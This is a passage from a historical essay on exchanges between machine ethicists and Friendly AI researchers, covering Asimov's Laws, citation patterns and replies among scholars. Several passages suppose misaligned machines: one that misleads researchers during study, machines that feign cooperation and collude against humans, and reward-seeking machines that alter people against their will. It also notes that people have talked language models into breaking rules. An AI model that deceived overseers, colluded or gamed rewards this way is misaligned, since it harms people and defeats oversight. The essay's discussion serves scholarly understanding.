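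He e-mailed what he called a handful of AI and robotics researchers he had met or whose papers he knew. He asked how far the Laws could be implemented in future intelligent robots, and explained that Asimov had meant them to be built so deeply into a robot's brain that it could not break them. Almost all answered, though he gave no exact number. He published five of the replies on *The 3 Laws of Robotics*, a page on the University of Memphis computer science site.

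None of the five thought that engineers could simply install the Laws. James Kuffner of Carnegie Mellon University asked what it means to "come to harm" and how he was supposed to encode that in a computer. Doug Blank of Bryn Mawr College wrote that most robots could not even recognise a person as a person, and that this was the easiest idea the Laws required. A robot would also have to understand harm and intentions, and predict the results of its actions.

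Blank was just as doubtful about building the Laws in at a deep level. The behaviour of a robot that understood so much would emerge from many lower-level systems, and no engineer would know the language those systems worked in. He compared the task to using brain surgery to stop people from breaking the law.

David Bourne, also at Carnegie Mellon, agreed that a robot should look before it moves its arm. But he argued that looking is also an action whose consequences the robot may need to check first, so the checking never ends. He also disliked the Third Law, because people make many mistakes when they give machines instructions. Most robots rightly refuse a command to move faster or push harder than their design allows, but under the Laws such a command would take priority over the robot's own safety. Anderson wanted Andrew to be able to refuse an order to destroy himself because obeying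 it would wrong him, whereas Bourne wanted a robot to refuse because the person giving the order had probably made a mistake.

Maja Matarić of the University of Southern California wrote that all roboticists knew the Laws but did not take them seriously enough to put them in any textbook. She described real safety software as complex and spread across the whole system, and did not think anyone could easily reduce it to a ranked list. She added that the general aims behind the Laws were a priority for any robot that deals with people.

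Aaron Sloman of the University of Birmingham made the widest range of objections. He called the Laws a form of "racialism or speciesism", arguing that a robot as intelligent as a person, with as many friends and dependents, should live under the same ethical rules. He also found "harm" too vague. A parent may forcibly hold back a child about to do something dangerous, but people might call it harm if a stranger did the same. And what benefits one person may harm another, or harm the same person later.

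Sloman also expected more intelligent machines to be less cruel than people, because they would have "far better goals to pursue". Muehlhauser and Helm rejected this kind of inference.

The most common complaint was about vague or difficult concepts, and Matarić and Sloman both mentioned conflicts between rules. Only Sloman objected on the robot's behalf. Nobody raised the fault that mattered most to the Friendly AI writers, which was that a machine would treat the Laws as an obstacle and try to get rid of them.

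McCauley did not claim that his survey was scientific. He chose the people himself, and five replies cannot show what a whole profession thought. They do suggest that few researchers would have defended the Laws. McCauley concluded that the Laws were impractical. He suggested that roboticists should hold themselves to something like the Hippocratic oath, which would preserve the Laws' spirit.

### Principles in ordinary language

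Kuffner wrote when a programmer had to turn a word like "harm" into code. By 2025 and 2026, developers were giving language models their principles in ordinary language. Anthropic, for example, publishes a long "constitution" that describes how its Claude models should behave. Kuffner's question now matters much less in everyday cases, because a current model can usually recognize that a parent who drags a child out of the road is protecting the child. Models have more trouble when people disagree, for example about whether a care home harms an old man by letting him smoke. No definition of harm would settle that disagreement, because it is about what matters in the man's life.

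Language models have also weakened the objection about literal interpretation, because they seldom miss a rule's purpose in ordinary situations. Bensinger's distinction between understanding a purpose and caring about it still matters, since people have repeatedly talked models into breaking rules that the models can state correctly. Blank partly expected this, as he thought a robot able to grasp all the necessary concepts would follow spoken rules "about as well as humans" do.

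A developer therefore has to test understanding and conduct separately. In the care home, she could describe a hundred situations to the robot and ask whether locking the bedrooms would harm the residents, then give it control of the locks in a hundred trials. Suppose it answers correctly 98 times but locks the doors wrongly in 10 of the trials. The manager still should not connect it to the locks, even though it can recognize harm in nearly all of the situations described.

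## What the two groups read, used and answered of each other's work

Machine ethicists and Friendly AI writers disagreed about how strict a machine should be and how far people should control it, and they could have debated these points in print. Four tests, from weakest to strongest, help measure how far they did: whether a writer cites the other group's work, uses one of its arguments, replies to one, or changes position because of one. A citation proves little, since an author can list a book after reading only its summary. A Friendly AI writer who lists Anderson's paper on the Three Laws passes the first test. To pass the second, the writer would have to use her claim that the Laws would wrong a robot like Andrew.

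### Who cited whom

Friendly AI writers cited machine ethicists fairly often from 2009 onwards. Six of the nineteen references in the superintelligence paper by Shulman and colleagues are about machine or robot ethics. Two later works have much longer reference lists. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2012 article in the philosophy journal *Topoi*, Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox proposed a new science of AI safety. Yampolskiy was a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Fox was a research associate of the Singularity Institute. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), by Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy, surveyed proposals for preventing disasters caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or surpass people in a wide variety of domains. Sotala worked at the Singularity Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence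 Research Institute.

The table counts references to anything that the Andersons, Wallach or Allen wrote or edited.

| Text | All references | By the Andersons, Wallach or Allen |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and colleagues | 19 | 3 |
| Yampolskiy and Fox | 89 | 6 |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy | More than 300 | At least 13 |

Machine ethicists cited Friendly AI writers much less often than those writers cited them. Anderson's 2005 paper on the Laws cites twelve works, none from the Singularity Institute, although the Institute had campaigned against the Laws the year before. Wallach and Allen discussed Friendly AI in *Moral Machines*, but McCluskey found the passage confused.

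Part of the reason is probably that the Institute published most of its early work on its own websites, where a philosopher searching the journals would not have found it. Its writers also had more to gain from academics' attention than academics had from theirs.

### Conferences and books in common

The two groups had several chances to meet. Hibbard submitted his paper on superintelligent machines to the 2005 symposium on machine ethics. Wallach's December 2006 lecture appeared in a journal of the Terasem Movement, an organisation interested in preserving human minds as software.

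Both groups also attended the conferences on computing and philosophy. Drew McDermott of Yale spoke at the North American one in 2008 on why ethics is a high hurdle for AI. The Institute's fellows went to the Asia-Pacific one in 2009. At the European one in 2010, Fox and Carl Shulman argued that a superintelligence need not be benevolent. The speakers may never have heard one another, since the meetings were on different continents.

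Two collections brought the groups closer together. The Andersons' *Machine Ethics* (2011) is mostly about simpler machines, but it includes J. Storrs Hall's chapter "Ethics for Self-Improving Machines". Machine ethicists often used James Moor's classification of ethical agents. Moor contributed to that volume and then co-edited *Singularity Hypotheses*, which contains Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter.

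In the same year, *Topoi* published "On How to Build a Moral Machine", by Paul Bello and Selmer Bringsjord, and an article in which Yampolskiy and Fox dismissed most work of that kind. Publication together does not by itself show that the two pairs of writers discussed each other's work.

### What Muehlhauser and Helm borrowed

Muehlhauser and Helm used machine ethicists' arguments. To explain why an order to maximise pleasure is dangerous, they quoted the Andersons' remark that "there can be no vagueness in the programming of a machine". A programmer would have to define pleasure, and the machine's behaviour would depend on the definition. If the programmer defined it as anything that works as a reward signal, in a brain or a computer, the machine could build trillions of tiny minds and raise each one's signal to the highest number it could reach.

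The Andersons had faced the same demand for precision in their own programs. They met it in MedEthEx, their medical adviser program, by using exact scores for only one kind of decision. Muehlhauser and Helm were thinking of a machine that would act everywhere, and feared that any precise statement of human values would be wrong.

Muehlhauser and Helm took from Wallach and Allen the point that a single rule, such as a ban on harming humans, can conflict with itself. They used it in a general argument against machines that follow rules, although Wallach and Allen still thought rules were useful in limited settings, where designers can foresee many of the conflicts.

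They also quoted Anthony Beavers, who had reviewed *Moral Machines*, as writing that philosophers still cannot agree on how to tell right from wrong after more than two thousand years of work on the question. This supported what they called the "moral theory merry-go-round", in which each new theory meets a new counterexample. For instance, a theory that makes promises binding might forbid someone on the way to a lunch appointment to stop and save a car crash victim.

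Each of these borrowings supports the claim that the problem is hard. Muehlhauser and Helm adopted none of the methods machine ethicists had proposed for solving it, such as learning a rule from ethicists' judgements. They still used the field's name, describing their aim as a machine ethics suitable for an intelligence explosion.

### Allen and Wallach's answer

Allen and Wallach replied to critics of *Moral Machines* in a chapter of the collection *Robot Ethics* (MIT Press, 2012). One criticism was that *Moral Machines* had not given Friendly AI the consideration it deserved.

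They answered that two communities had formed around different expectations. Most computer scientists were busy with basic problems and expected slow progress, but others believed that someone would soon build human-like or superhuman systems. Machine ethicists worked on safety with slow progress in mind, while the Singularity Institute and its allies worked on it expecting such systems soon and were concerned with dangers to humanity's existence.

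Allen and Wallach mentioned Yudkowsky's work on goal systems that stay stable as a machine changes. If he succeeded, they wrote, the result would clearly be valuable for artificial moral agents. But they asked whether anyone would succeed, and what other technical problems researchers would have to solve first. They compared the question to machine learning, where everyone agreed that machines able to learn to make moral decisions would be tremendously useful, but discussing how to apply better learning methods was speculative until those methods existed. They ended by noting that more projects now offered the two communities a chance to work together, "a prospect we encourage".

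This reply to the complaint of neglect is courteous, but it does not address the Friendly AI writers' arguments. Shulman and colleagues had argued in 2009 that research on superintelligence must begin before anyone knows when it will be needed, because the need might arise suddenly. That argument, if accepted, rules out waiting for the technology. Allen and Wallach neither accepted it nor explained why a sudden need is unlikely or why early research would not help. Their comparison with machine learning also supports their position less than they wanted, because people can usefully ask what could go wrong with a learning machine before they can build a good one.

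The member who posted the passage on LessWrong wrote, "Meh. Not much to this." They thought Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter might help connect the two communities, and called Beavers's chapter the most interesting in *Robot Ethics*.

Other members discussed the disagreement better than either side had in its published work. One agreed with Allen and Wallach that nobody knew what an AGI would look like. It might work more like a human brain than like a machine that maximises a score, and human morality might exist only in a fuzzy form that nobody can state mathematically. In that case, much of the theory of Friendly AI would not apply. The commenter suggested first building a machine less intelligent than a human, so that researchers could see how it worked before designing a safer one.

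Another member saw two difficulties with this. Much of what researchers learned from a weak machine might not hold for a stronger one, and they might not know which parts would. They would also find it hard to judge a program's intelligence without running it, and a machine that turned out to be too clever might feed them misleading data so that the final AI would not share their values. The member said he or she would do the same if aliens dissected a human mind to impose their morality on humanity.

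The first commenter accepted both points but thought the problem would be even harder to solve without practical experience. The commenter also doubted that researchers would jump straight past dog-level and then human-level intelligence. The disagreement is mostly about how large the steps in machine intelligence will be. Researchers will probably notice a machine's first clumsy attempts to deceive them if the steps are small, but they might get no such warning if a step is large.

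### The charge of no real progress

Yampolskiy and Fox were much less polite. They wrote that the rapid growth of research on the ethics and safety of intelligent machines "has not brought real progress", because most papers did little more than argue about which existing school of ethics to build into a machine. Their article grew out of "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach", a talk Yampolskiy gave at a conference in Thessaloniki in October 2011.

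They named four of the schools: Kantian, utilitarian, Jewish and "deontological" (based on duties or rules). Their examples of the last were Asimov's "Runaround" and a 2007 article by the Andersons. The label fits both, since the Laws and Ross's theory each set out an agent's duties. But it groups the Andersons with the author whose Laws they had rejected, and hides that they preferred Ross because any of his duties can give way to a stronger one. The charge also overlooks what the Andersons had built, including MedEthEx and the robot that reminded patients to take their medicine.

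The fairer complaint is that machine ethicists discussed only machines of roughly human intelligence or below, although Wallach and Allen did so deliberately.

For machines beyond that level, Yampolskiy and Fox wanted a safety mechanism that would still work after thousands of generations of self-improvement without human help. They thought no rule could do this, because a superintelligence could probably outwit any constraint. Ideally, each generation would prove that its next upgrade was safe.

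Yampolskiy and Fox admitted that researchers were still "unable to prove goal preservation formally". One obstacle is Löb's theorem, which, as they put it, shows that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that it is sound. Suppose a machine accepts an upgrade only if it can prove that the upgrade will be safe, and the upgraded machine will decide what is safe by proving things in the same formal system. The first machine would have to prove that whatever the system proves is true, which the theorem shows it cannot do in general. If real progress means a method that works for a superintelligence, Friendly AI had not made any either.

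Although Yampolskiy and Fox were dismissive, they used and answered some of Allen's work. In 2000 Allen and two co-authors discussed a "Moral Turing Test", which a machine would pass by answering moral questions as people do. Yampolskiy and Fox objected that such a test measures how well a machine predicts people's answers, while the machine's makers need to know whether it will act on moral principles. They took a second objection from the 2000 paper itself, that people make moral mistakes even by their own standards, so a machine that copied them would copy the mistakes.

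Yampolskiy and Fox also discussed the rights of robots, Anderson's main concern, without citing her paper on the Laws. They thought engineers should build intelligent machines as tools and leave out whatever gives humans rights, such as the capacity to suffer and the desire for freedom. They also thought engineers should avoid making the machines look very human, in case people start to demand civil rights for them. Nobody would then build a robot like Andrew or have to decide whether to free him. But engineers would have to know how to leave out suffering, and Anderson expected people to find it very hard to tell whether a machine had moral standing. Yampolskiy and Fox partly conceded the difficulty, writing that a flexible general intelligence might be able to feel pain, especially if its makers modelled it on a human, and that some experiments on it would then be unethical.

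They gave one of their most detailed replies to someone outside both groups, the economist Robin Hanson. In a 2009 blog post, Hanson had argued that people should care less about what robots want than about whether they obey the law. He argued that if robots get what they want mainly by trading, people need not worry much about their goals. He thought people could have a good future even when robots are vastly more capable than they are, if the robots used the same law to keep the peace with humans as with one another.

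Yampolskiy and Fox answered that a machine far more powerful than the state would not fear the state's punishments or need anything that people could offer. That is a good reply if there is only one such machine. Hanson imagined many, which might all want to keep the law because each needed protection from the others. Even so, the machines could keep a law among themselves that left people out.

No machine ethicist seems to have answered the charge of no real progress by 2015. In *A Case for Machine Ethics in Modeling Human-Level Intelligent Agents*, Boyles (2018) later connected machine ethics directly with the singularity, the hypothetical point at which machines surpass human intelligence. He described researchers working on artificial moral agents as trying to ensure that human values survive it.

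### What the 2015 survey did with machine ethics

In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy cited Susan Anderson's 2011 chapter as one of ten works that criticise the Laws. They then said the Laws' two main faults are that they are too ambiguous to implement and that, once defined exactly, they contradict each other in many situations. Neither was the point of Anderson's chapter, and the survey doesn't report her view that the Laws would wrong a robot.

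They made far more use of Wallach and Allen. The part of the survey about giving machines safe goals follows their division of designs into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. It counts as top-down both the Laws and Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which aims at what people would want if they knew more. Yampolskiy (2012), in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, had already put the Laws and Friendly AI under one heading, "self-monitoring". Yudkowsky had campaigned against the Laws and probably would not have welcomed being grouped with them. The top-down label also doesn't fit CEV very well, because the programmers would specify a procedure and the machine would get most of its goals from people's minds.

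But the classification led to a useful criticism. Wallach had listed three problems for top-down designs: moral theories leave it unclear when to stop counting consequences, a machine faces the frame problem, and it needs a reliable supply of current background knowledge. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought some of these problems would become easier with AGI, since building one would require solving the frame problem.

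But they saw that CEV might face a similar difficulty. On one interpretation, the machine would have to model the values of everyone on Earth and how those values would change as people talked to one another, became more intelligent and decided which values to keep. This might take an enormous amount of computing power. The machine would also have to behave safely from the start, or it might do vast damage before it had worked out what people valued. A researcher at Yudkowsky's own institute was therefore making a machine ethicist's kind of objection to Yudkowsky's best-known proposal.

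Sotala and Yampolskiy described the Andersons' programs as early work on simple "value learning" systems, which try to work out what people value instead of starting with a complete list. They objected that the programs could learn how to settle conflicts between the duties they already had, but had little ability to discover a moral rule that did not fit those duties. For example, if ethicists judged a case by whether the doctor had kept a promise, MedEthEx could not record that reason under any of its three duties. They suggested that better models of moral reasoning, perhaps drawing on neuroscience and moral psychology, might help.

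The survey also contains a substantial reply to Hall. Hall expected self-improving machines to compete with one another, so that any trait that put a machine at a serious disadvantage would disappear. He therefore looked for traits that would survive competition and also make machines treat people well. His list included long planning horizons, guaranteed honesty and self-interest. He argued that a machine that wants nothing for itself is hard to punish, whereas the community can both reward and punish a self-interested one.

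Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that competition would favour a machine that appeared cooperative but behaved selfishly whenever it could get away with it. Cooperation is also most beneficial between equals. They cited research in which people who felt powerful placed less value on people with less power, ignored social norms more, and were less distressed by others' suffering. Machines much stronger than people might therefore cooperate among themselves and exploit humans together. The research concerns human minds, so it cannot show how a machine would feel about the weak, but the argument about incentives does not depend on it, because a self-interested machine loses a reason to cooperate once nobody can punish it.

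### Who changed their mind?

Yampolskiy's two articles differ sharply on machine ethics. In 2012 he and Fox wrote that most of the field's papers did little more than compare schools of ethics. In the survey, he and Sotala counted value learning and human-like architectures among the most promising long-term approaches. The section on human-like architectures draws heavily on machine ethicists' work, including Guarini's neural network, Wallach and Allen's use of virtue ethics, and their interest in LIDA, the software model of human thought. But Yampolskiy did not withdraw the earlier criticism, and the more favourable view may have been Sotala's.

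Hibbard had proposed training machines by rewarding them for human happiness, and in 2005 he thought it absurd that a superintelligent machine would settle for smiling dolls. In 2012 he published a correction, "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column". According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he retracted his proposals based on reinforcement learning because a machine could earn the greatest reward by altering people to be as happy as possible, even against their will.

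This is close to what Hibbard's critics had told him for years, except that here the machine tampers with real people instead of making dolls. It is weak evidence of exchange between the two groups, because Hibbard was never a typical machine ethicist and had been arguing with the Institute since at least 2003.
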